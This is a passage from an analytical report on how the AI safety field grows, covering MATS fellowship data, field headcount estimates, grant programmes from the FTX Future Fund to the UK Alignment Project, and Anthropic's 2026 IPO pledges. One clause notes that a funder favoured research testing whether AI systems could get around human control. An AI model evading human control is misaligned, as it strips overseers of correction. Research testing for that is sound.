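If he is right, Redwood's original plan was weak because it separated the people who had ideas from the people who would spend years working on them, and more staff could not fix that. His view also fits Forethought's list of eight projects, most of which still needed a founder. A donor could fund a team for every project and get little from those without a founder.

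The evidence for this view is mostly Karnofsky's experience. Every famous project seems to have had an obsessive leader, but so did many forgotten ones, so looking only at successes can be misleading. Nan Ransohoff, who makes a similar argument, gives the example of D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign to eradicate smallpox. A forum commenter thought that such leaders were often the public face of a much larger team. An owner may be necessary but not sufficient. Redwood's founders, for example, were committed to their work, but their commitment didn't help them work out how many people to hire.

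### How an organisation learns whether to grow

A commercial startup gets some of this information from its customers. If people buy a product, keep using it and recommend it, the company has a reason to hire more staff. If they don't, it runs out of money unless investors provide more. Customers can be wrong about what is good for them, but their spending is at least partly independent of the founders' and investors' hopes.

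AI safety groups have no such test of whether they are making AI safer. One of Kidd's critics observed that they learn mainly from funders, AI companies and their peers in the San Francisco Bay Area. These sources are not very independent of one another. Open Philanthropy supplied most of Redwood's money, its co-chief executive sat on Redwood's board, and many of its staff worked in the office Redwood ran. This close contact let Open Philanthropy see unpublished work and give good advice, which Thomas at first ignored. It also meant Redwood had less need to convince outsiders.

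Goodfire has customers, but they can only tell it whether its tools are useful to them. Apollo's tests are useful to AI companies, but those companies may prefer not to hear some of the results. Demand for either organization's work could grow quickly while the danger from AI stayed the same.

Funders can partly make up for the missing signal by funding a small team first and agreeing in advance what result would justify a larger one. This works best where an experiment can clearly fail, as Redwood's did. If Redwood's later hiring had depended on a result that clear, it would probably have grown more slowly and laid off fewer people.

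## Training new researchers at MATS

An organisation that is ready to grow still needs people to hire. MATS, which describes itself as the largest fellowship in AI safety, trains some of them by pairing newcomers with experienced researchers for ten to twelve weeks. It began in the winter of 2021–22 as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Most fellows work in Berkeley or London. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. Each fellow also gets a stipend, housing, meals, computing power and a research manager.

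| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 429 | 2,203 |
| Fellows | 63 | 126 offers |
| Share accepted | 15% | 5.7% |
| Mentors | About 20 | About 100 |
| Stipend | $4,800 a month | $15,000 for 12 weeks |

In autumn 2026, MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field (MATS, 2026). For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and offered technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing.

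In an appeal for donations, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so 20 more places in a cohort would cost about $816,000. Mentors would also do less of their own research.

### How MATS chooses fellows

Until 2026, each mentor's team largely reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell short and to grade the rest. For applicants to experimental projects, research skills made up half the grade, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 804 people reached the final stage and applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take.

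It is difficult to choose applicants who will do well. In an unsigned analysis of its own records, MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

The test may still be useful for screening the whole pool of applicants. Mentors rate only the people they accept, and MATS (2024) found that 40% of those accepted in winter 2023–24 had a perfect score. A test can't distinguish between people with perfect scores, even if it reliably identifies applicants who can't program.

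In the four cohorts before summer 2026, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. This is only mild evidence that a field can grow without getting weaker, because mentors may judge fellows by whatever standard they have become used to.

### What alumni do afterwards

Kidd says that 80% of those who finished MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety and 10% have founded safety organisations or teams, including Apollo Research. He doesn't explain in the appeal how MATS arrived at these figures, but its published surveys show how such figures can mislead.

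MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Seventy-two (46%) replied, and 78% of those were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies. MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect, since engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

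A perfect response rate would still leave a harder problem. MATS selects people who are talented and already interested in AI safety, and many of them might have entered the field without it. Suppose a share p of fellows enter the field after MATS, and a share q would have entered anyway. If an extra fellow costs c, the cost of each researcher the field would otherwise not have had is

c / (p − q)

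With c at $40,800 and p at Kidd's figure of 80%, the answer depends heavily on q.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|
| 0% | $51,000 |
| 37% | $95,000 |
| 60% | $204,000 |
| 75% | $816,000 |

Nobody knows q. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of fellows said that without MATS they might have spent the winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done so with one. That suggests q is up to 37%, but it could be higher because some of the others might have entered the field a year later. The table leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but became better researchers, or started sooner, because of MATS. One in ten respondents to the 2024 survey said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and an alumnus said that Apollo Research would not exist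 without MATS.

Among the 2025 respondents, 32 said MATS gave them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more productive, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another. In that case, the alumnus benefits but the field doesn't gain a researcher. A CV or reference can still help the employer choose the better candidate.

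MATS could get a much better estimate of how many people it adds to the field by following the applicants it narrowly turned down. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list, each of whom at least one mentor had considered good enough to rank. If the share of them working on AI safety three years later were nearly as high as the share of fellows, MATS would have added few people.

### Applications grow faster than the field

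In November 2025, Kidd reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers working in the field only 1.25-fold. At these rates, fellowship applications double in about 14 months and the number of working researchers in about 37. The number of fellowship applications per working researcher rises 44% a year and about triples in three years.

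MATS's own totals fit the first part of this. Applicants rose from 429 to 2,203 in about two and a half years, which is growth of 1.9-fold a year.

The comparison needs some care because applicants are counted each year, while researchers are a running total. If a field of 600 grows by 25%, a net 150 people join. If that number then rose 1.8-fold, 270 would join the following year and the field would grow by 36%. Steady growth of 25% therefore means the number joining also rises by only 25% a year, well below the growth in applications. Kidd did not say how he measured the number of researchers.

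Some of the extra applications may not represent extra talent, because people can apply to several programmes and reapply after a rejection. Recruiters in the field also say that applications written with AI are a growing problem. But other fellowships are also training large numbers of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing about hiring, projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026.

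### How many people work on AI safety

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work, including policy, governance and advocacy. He listed every organisation he could find and made an informed guess at the number of people working on AI safety at each, based on its website, LinkedIn page and publications.

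McAleese found that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year and technical FTEs by 21%. These rates are close to Kidd's 25%, but Kidd had given McAleese data on organisations, so his estimates and Kidd's may not be independent. For non-technical work, McAleese estimated growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line also fitted his data well, which would mean that the percentage rate is falling.

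McAleese's method probably understates how fast the technical field grew. He assumed that each organisation had been as large in earlier years as it was in 2025, so he counted Google DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015. McAleese had estimated about 50, and he agreed that this was too high.

A model he built in 2022 implied 484 technical FTEs in 2025, but he counted 620, later revised to 604. Some of the gap arose because he had found more organisations, so the gap doesn't show that the field was 25% larger than he expected.

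The 2025 count may also be too low. An academic pointed out that it measures employment at AI safety organisations and misses university researchers who don't call their work AI safety. It also listed 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had more than 100. However, someone at a Cambridge research centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from transformative AI.

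No reliable count for 2026 exists, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists one among its highest priorities for publication. At McAleese's growth rate, 604 technical FTEs would have grown to about 730 by September 2026. A 2026 tally of AI safety papers suggests that the wider field is much larger, because only 150 of that year's 954 papers had support from a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of nine papers had such support.

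If 80% of the year's fellows stayed in the field, as Kidd reports for MATS, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would join a technical workforce that McAleese's figures put at about 730. The real number of newcomers must be smaller, because some fellows attend more than one programme and some programmes are short or remote. But even if 730 is a large undercount, many of the fellows who want to stay will probably not find a lasting job.

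### Which step is scarce

In 2023 money was one of the limits on how many fellows MATS could take. It could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 more people. By late 2025 Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, though he was still raising money to expand. MATS now also needs more staff to expand. Its *Recruiting Lead* (2026) is a job advertisement for someone to help double the size of its team by filling more than 40 posts a year.

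MATS described mentors' time as its main constraint in 2024, when 95% of mentors said taking one more fellow would slow their own research. Since then, the number of mentors per cohort has risen about fivefold, while the number of fellows has only doubled. Finding people willing to mentor for a few months no longer seems to be the main difficulty.

Supervising an employee for years is a much larger commitment. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that even when they had money to hire, many organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and preferred candidates they or a trusted colleague had already worked with. Hiring this way solves the problem for each employer but worsens the field's shortage of supervisors, because juniors who can't get jobs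 don't go on to supervise others.

Funders can do something about this. Kidd wants to start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers, which could add supervisors faster than waiting for new graduates to gain experience. Research managers can also take over some of a mentor's work. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that good research managers are particularly hard to find but needn't be excellent researchers themselves, so employers could look for them in other fields.

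Selection is a bottleneck too. Many fellowships leave places unfilled, even while rejecting what is often more than 97% of applicants. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Both might be right, because a short trial can identify people who work well under supervision, but it takes a longer one to tell who can work independently.

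AI may also soon reduce the number of junior jobs. MATS sorts researchers into Iterators, who run experiments in an established direction, Connectors, who find new directions, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an earlier MATS report based on 31 interviews, found strong demand for experienced Iterators at the leading AI companies. Employers still wanted them in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

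Flynn and Soares thought the scarcest ability was finding new research plans. That is awkward for MATS, where fellows usually work within a mentor's research area. MATS can probably train many more people to carry out a research plan, but nobody has shown that it can train people to find a new one. The high share of alumni who start organisations is encouraging, though people who would have started one anyway may be especially likely to apply.

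### What employers say about the people they reject

The most common complaint is that candidates can't work without close guidance. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Teichman's interviewees said much the same, and especially emphasized "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question and drop an unpromising one.

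They also complained that junior engineers often accept AI-written code without noticing that it is badly designed, so somebody has to rewrite it later. They said many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know which government agencies exist or how a policy becomes law. Teichman's interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government, which supports the reader who told Flynn that strategists needed experience inside institutions.

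Employers' reports don't prove that the rejected candidates were weak. In 2026 two interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and to seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. Some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials, and some couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to go further. Other jobs stayed empty for months. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

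Some interviewees thought employers were testing for familiarity with the AI safety community instead of ability. Employers asked candidates about the events and programmes they had attended, and had trouble judging careers in other industries. The sample can't show how common this is, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject. Rejected applicants and employers also have reasons to blame each other.

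There is less evidence about other kinds of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no recent public information about what governance organisations need, and no solid data on whether the field lacks leaders or founders. It also warns that much of its evidence comes from Kidd and MATS, who run a training programme and have an interest in saying the field is short of trained people. Several reports of a talent shortage may therefore rest on a few people's impressions.

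### Whether training helps AI companies build more capable systems

A programme that teaches machine learning research and introduces participants to staff at AI companies could end up supplying those companies with engineers who make AI more powerful. An alumnus could also take a safety job and later move to another team.

In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities. For transparency, MATS also listed two alumni who answered after it had compiled the statistics. One of these three people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked there on both pretraining and alignment, and the third was helping start-ups intended to improve safety.

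These numbers are reassuring but weak evidence. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and someone who had left safety work would have less reason to answer a survey about it. The survey was also done in 2024, before the AI companies' recent growth. Respondents classified their own work, which is often hard to do because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

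The usual reply is that many fellows would have gone into industry anyway. In winter 2023–24, 21% said that without MATS they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and one fellow thought they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI company. MATS could reduce the number of such people working on capabilities, even if some later return to it. Some safety work can also only be done inside AI companies. Teichman's interviewees explained that a safeguard has to reduce harmful answers without making the model less accurate or worse at coding, and outsiders can't practise this on a company's real systems.

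Another reply is that safety is the smaller field, so each new researcher adds proportionally more to it. Suppose 10,000 people build the most advanced models and 1,100 work on safety. One more person adds 0.01% to the first group and about 0.09% to the second. If equal percentage changes mattered equally, training would do more good than harm as long as at least one new researcher in ten worked on safety. But a percentage increase in safety staff may not offset the same increase in capabilities staff, especially if capabilities work leaves less time for safety research that has to be done in sequence. The calculation also treats everyone as equally productive, though MATS deliberately looks for exceptional people, and a few of them could matter a great deal to a company.

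The worry is therefore strongest for fellows who would otherwise have stayed out of AI. One alumnus told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and gave less than a 70% chance that the change was for the better. MATS could help settle this by publishing which teams its alumni work on several years later, including alumni who don't answer its surveys.

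## Grant programmes from the FTX Future Fund to the Alignment Project

Grants are open to fellows who leave MATS without a job, professors who want to start working on AI safety, and founders who want to hire a team. They let a donor pay for research without employing anyone or running a laboratory, but someone still has to decide which proposals to fund. Three large programmes between 2022 and 2026 made that decision in different ways.

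### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI and pandemics. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the EA Forum's topic page *Future Fund*, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* lists a team of only four people: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. In 2017, Beckstead had been looking for a scalable way to use many people.

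Four people could not find and examine hundreds of projects alone, so they tested ways of sharing the work. Anyone could apply during a three-week open call. In "regranting", the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and asked them to find projects through their own contacts. The staff also chose some grants themselves. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) gave these rounded figures for the first four months.

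| Method | Grants | Total | Spent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

The Future Fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4%. *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* reports that two people read each application and that the staff regularly consulted over a dozen outside advisers. The staff decided most cases within about two weeks. The call still took about twice as much of their time as they had hoped, and they thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour.

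The fund's staff were happier with regranting, which took less than half as much of their time per dollar. They usually approved a regrantor's choice within 72 hours, after checking for possible harm and conflicts of interest. One regrantor had read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund agreed within a day, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. One reader asked whether the comparison counted regrantors' time, which matters because the fund had partly shifted the work of judging grants from its staff to regrantors.

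After four months, the Future Fund's staff could say which method was quick and which grants looked sensible, but not whether the research was good. They planned a systematic review in October. The fund had partly randomised who joined the regranting programme, which would have made a fair comparison easier. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund closed, and the review seems never to have appeared.

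Many grantees whose money had arrived after 11 August had to return it through the bankruptcy process, and the fund may never have paid some of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by the collapse, as Stern announced in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. It later wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the Future Fund had left "a sizable funding gap".

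A grantee who has left a career can't easily return to it when the money stops. Even before FTX collapsed, one independent researcher complained that people might study for a year to qualify for a one-year project and then not know who would pay them next. A fund that spends quickly but depends on one donor passes much of the risk of losing funding to its grantees.

### Open Philanthropy's call for technical research

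Open Philanthropy was much larger and had been making grants for a decade, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), thought it had spent too slowly on technical AI safety research. He wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had committed roughly $50 million to this work in 2024. It had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and one search for an experienced outsider to run the programme had failed. Its earlier spending on technical work had also produced disappointing results. Berger thought it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful, because researchers could now test predicted dangers on real systems.

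In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited applications in 21 research areas and set aside roughly $40 million for the following five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. That was about $8 million a month, compared with about $4 million a month in 2024. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. If Open Philanthropy was interested, the applicants sent a full proposal, and a decision would take about two more months. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and they could pay for computing, a single project, a professor's new laboratory or a whole new organisation.

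Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It does not seem to have published the number of applications or awards, so other funders can't learn much from the experiment. It intended to spend about twice as fast as before, but we don't know whether it did, or whether the additional projects were as good as the earlier ones.

### The Alignment Project

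The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners had raised this to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

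In the first of two stages, the Institute judged every proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality and likely usefulness, and on the team's ability. In the second, each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a member of the Institute's staff, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed it. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, first-stage results were due a week after the deadline. If the Institute kept to this timetable, it rejected seven out of eight applicants in a week. If two people each spent half an hour on each of 800 applications, the reading would take 800 hours, or a full week's work for 20 people.

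Under the guidance, final decisions were due by 19 November. The government announced the awards on 20 February, although the winners may have heard earlier. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also said a second round would follow, and the Institute expected to open it that summer. The Institute's page on *The Alignment Project* has since said the Institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but does not explain why.

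| | FTX Future Fund | Open Philanthropy's call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $132 million, of which $20 million for AI | About $40 million planned | £27 million |
| Time | Four months | Five months planned | Seven months from launch to announced awards |
| Applications | Over 1,700 to the open call | Not published | Over 800 |
| Awards | 69 from the open call, 262 in all | Not published | 60 |
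| Judges | Four or five staff, outside advisers, over 100 regrantors | Staff, with technical advisers | Institute staff, expert reviewers, a moderation board |
| Assessment of results | Only the staff's early impressions | None published | Too early |

The Alignment Project's most encouraging result is that it brought in people from outside the field. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. The Future Fund had also hoped its open call would attract newcomers, but most of the applications it liked came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism movement. The Alignment Project had twice as long to find applicants, government backing and a narrower subject, and we can't tell which made the difference.

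### Telling good proposals from bad

A funder can easily sign a hundred more grant agreements, but has to understand each project to judge whether it is worth funding. In most of medicine or engineering, reviewers can check whether a team's earlier work led to a treatment or a machine. Reviewers in alignment have much less to go on, because experts disagree about which past research was useful.

The Future Fund's staff spent much of their time on borderline applications. First reviewers scored about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of these (about 61) and rejected about 280. Nearly all of its 69 awards therefore came from the fifth of applications that looked best on a first reading. Rejecting the rest was fairly quick, since most had little to do with the fund's aims.

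Nobody knows how many of those rejections were mistakes. One reader suggested that the fund score every application and, a few years later, compare the projects just above the cut-off with those just below it. MATS could similarly follow the applicants it narrowly turned down. Another suggestion was for the fund to decide some cases at random. Either method would show what a marginal grant achieves, but the fund would have to keep track of the people it turned away, and somebody would still have to judge the results.

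Funders who lack time tend to rely on credentials, published work and recommendations. In a 2021 online discussion about how to turn more money into AI safety research, one participant pointed out that this makes it hard to start a new group, because the group needs a grant to do the work that would earn it a reputation. New organisations then appear only as fast as people leave established ones to found them. An unknown founder has a better chance with a project that is easy to check, such as a hostel for researchers, because a donor can see whether the building exists and is occupied.

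The same participant imagined a funder who could spend four days on each proposal, talk to the applicant daily for a week, and then check on progress weekly. Spending four days on each of the Future Fund's 340 promising applications would have taken one person about six years. Thirty reviewers could have finished in about ten weeks, but they would have needed to understand the research, and people with that knowledge are usually busy with research themselves.

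Qualified judges may also have ties to the applicants. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build an AI system with minimal drive to act on its own. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That doesn't mean he influenced the award, and in a small field, excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people able to assess the work.

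More grantmakers would help. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that a new recruit on the AI teams at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. This is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the role's importance, but the claim fits Berger's account of 2024, when Open Philanthropy had money and too few people to spend it. If one recruit directs that much money, that person's taste could decide what dozens of researchers work on.

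### Pleasing the funder

Participants in the 2021 discussion also worried about how applicants would respond to large sums. One argued that spending a lot of money selects for something, whether or not the funder means it to. If funders can't recognise good alignment research, grants will go to the people best at looking good to them. This was described in the discussion as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The same participant thought that paying many small teams to try different approaches was sensible at the time, but would stop working if the sums became large enough.

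Another participant replied that a shortage of money makes the problem worse, because idealistic researchers learn from each rejection to propose what funders seem to want. Fewer rejections should therefore mean less imitation. In the extreme case, where everyone received an unconditional income, nobody would need to please a funder.

Others wanted funders to screen out fraud and dangerous projects and otherwise fund anyone who sincerely wanted to try. They expected good work to become known and mediocre work to be forgotten. Critics doubted this because the field has no reliable way to identify mediocre work. Readers judge research partly by its online votes and by what well-known researchers say about it, and applicants can tailor their work to win votes and praise too.

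The Future Fund's experience supports the warning. Beckstead and colleagues found that many applicants had forced their projects to fit the fund's published interests. The fund had also asked for projects that could become very large, meaning ones that would start small and grow if they worked, but some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once.

It also exposes a weakness in the reply. The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller fund for similar work, accepted 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another, while the Future Fund accepted 4%. The Future Fund rejected a larger share despite having more money, because its money and publicity attracted so many more applicants. The reply could still be right if funding ever grew faster than the number of applicants, or if funders could discourage irrelevant applications.

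The Future Fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. Some readers thought a list would help applicants, but others feared that applicants would study a regrantor's blog to tailor their proposals. One reader reported that a former grantmaker had left the job partly because people flattered them. Keeping the names private reduces flattery and tailored proposals, but it favours people who already know a regrantor.

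Open Philanthropy's call gave applicants more explicit guidance. It marked eight of its 21 areas as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could get around human control. It set a high bar for three others and encouraged applicants to choose a different area if they could. One of the three was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which Soares would probably consider the most important. Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well. This probably saved time for both sides and made the evaluators' decisions better informed, but it gave researchers with unusual ideas an incentive to propose something else.

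The Alignment Project may have reduced the pressure by funding people like Bergemann and Morris, whose careers don't depend on AI safety donors and who can therefore disagree with the Institute more freely. But four weeks of work with the Institute's staff could either improve a proposal or make it resemble what the reviewers already believed. Outsiders can also present their existing research as alignment, and reviewers have to decide how relevant it is. For instance, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training. A reviewer would need to understand both training methods and alignment to judge how much this work would help with safety.

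All of this evidence concerns how people apply. Nobody has compared the later work of applicants who changed their plans to suit a funder with that of applicants who didn't, so the damage could be slight or serious. A researcher who drops a bad idea for one that Open Philanthropy favours may even do better work.

### Whether the field has tried anything large

Aschenbrenner's argument in 2023 for billion-dollar projects implies that ordinary grants are a poor test of what money can do. Another writer argued similarly that year about the supposed shortage of talent, saying that if very few people can do useful alignment research, the field should spend far more on finding and training them, as basketball teams do with anyone over seven feet tall. The writer listed ideas that would need something like a government's budget, including a permanent income for everyone working only on alignment,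 a network of alignment universities, and a rent-free town where researchers could live near one another. A donor can't test most of these by adding a little money to what exists, because a tenth of a university network may achieve much less than a tenth of what the whole network would.

None of the three programmes funded a billion-dollar project in AI safety. The Future Fund's largest listed regrant for AI was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. Grants normally went up to $5 million in Open Philanthropy's call and £1 million in the Alignment Project. Poor results from these grants would not show that a much larger project would fail.

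The Future Fund looked for projects that could grow to this size, and was disappointed. One reader thought three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to design an organisation. Another, with connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The fund's disappointment is therefore weak evidence that such projects don't exist. But the eight projects on a list Forethought published four years later also mostly needed founders, so the deadline was probably not the only cause of the shortage.

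Coefficient Giving has since asked groups it already funds to plan for more money. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, two of its grantmakers recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, more than three times what Redwood had received in total by March 2023. Redwood now has a much clearer research direction, so the grant should help show whether such clarity lets a group that once failed to absorb money use far more of it.

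One very large grant takes less of a funder's time than a hundred smaller ones, because the recipient's managers decide how to use the money. But the funder still relies on their judgement, and a mistake affects the whole sum. MIRI's leaders might have found it harder to give up on their 2017 programme if it had been a billion-dollar project.

### What donors spent up to 2025

Estimates of yearly spending on AI safety differ in what they count. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put the total for 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on the field in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

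The most detailed public estimate dates from 2023. It is based on the main funders' grant records, includes only grants aimed at risks from advanced AI, and excludes Open Philanthropy's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting. These are its figures for 2022.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million (February to August) |
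| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million |
| Total | $117 million |

The total leaves out smaller donors, who probably added a few million dollars, and safety teams at AI companies. Those teams cost about $32 million a year by the same estimate, which multiplied their likely size by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. But the total may be too high, because FTX's collapse may have prevented the payment of some grants. Yearly changes can mislead, since the estimate counts a five-year grant entirely in the year the funder makes it.

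The figures for 2017 and 2022 imply that spending grew by about 67% a year, or 57% without the Future Fund. McAleese found that technical staff grew by about 21% a year over a longer period. If both rates are roughly right, spending per researcher rose considerably, which could mean higher salaries, more computing or more money for work that head counts leave out. But the two spending figures come from different methods, and McAleese's method probably understates the growth in staff.

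Philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025 was very probably well above the $117 million of 2022, but the public figures don't allow a good estimate of how far above. Coefficient Giving reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that its giving to all causes rose by more than 50% in 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, which collects figures for individual funders, puts that giving at around $1 billion, but its compiler did not know how much went to AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving doesn't list publicly. The bulletin also says that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, though some of this may have gone to causes other than AI safety.

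## The Anthropic and OpenAI windfalls of 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its founders, many of its employees and the company itself had already promised a large part of this wealth to charity or other public purposes. Donors gave about $117 million to AI safety in 2022, and just 1% of what the founders promised would be nearly ten times that. OpenAI's non-profit parent also began spending from an enormous fortune in 2026.

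### Four promises at Anthropic

The largest sum comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press report on the listing, carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, values this at $112 billion at the listing price. The share counts in Anthropic's prospectus support the figure. Each founder holds about 232 to 245 million shares, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026), so 80% of the seven holdings is worth between $108 billion and $114 billion at the listing price of $83. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the same promise was worth about $38 billion in February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Its value has therefore roughly tripled in nine months, and it could fall just as fast.

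Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. TechCrunch estimates that this is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the board can add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It might make large donations to established non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

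The other two promises are employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in a programme that lets them pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company matches their gifts with its own shares, adding three for each share from longer-serving staff and one for each share from newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 million, charities therefore receive $4 million.

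| Promise | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Each founder | A public promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | Anthropic | The company sets the shares aside but controls the spending |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Each employee | Depends on employees keeping their word |
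| Company match | $53 billion | The employee whose gift it matches | The company has reserved shares, but owes them only if the employee gives |

These values use different share prices, so adding them gives only a rough total. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, which would be $300 billion at the listing valuation.

### When the money can move

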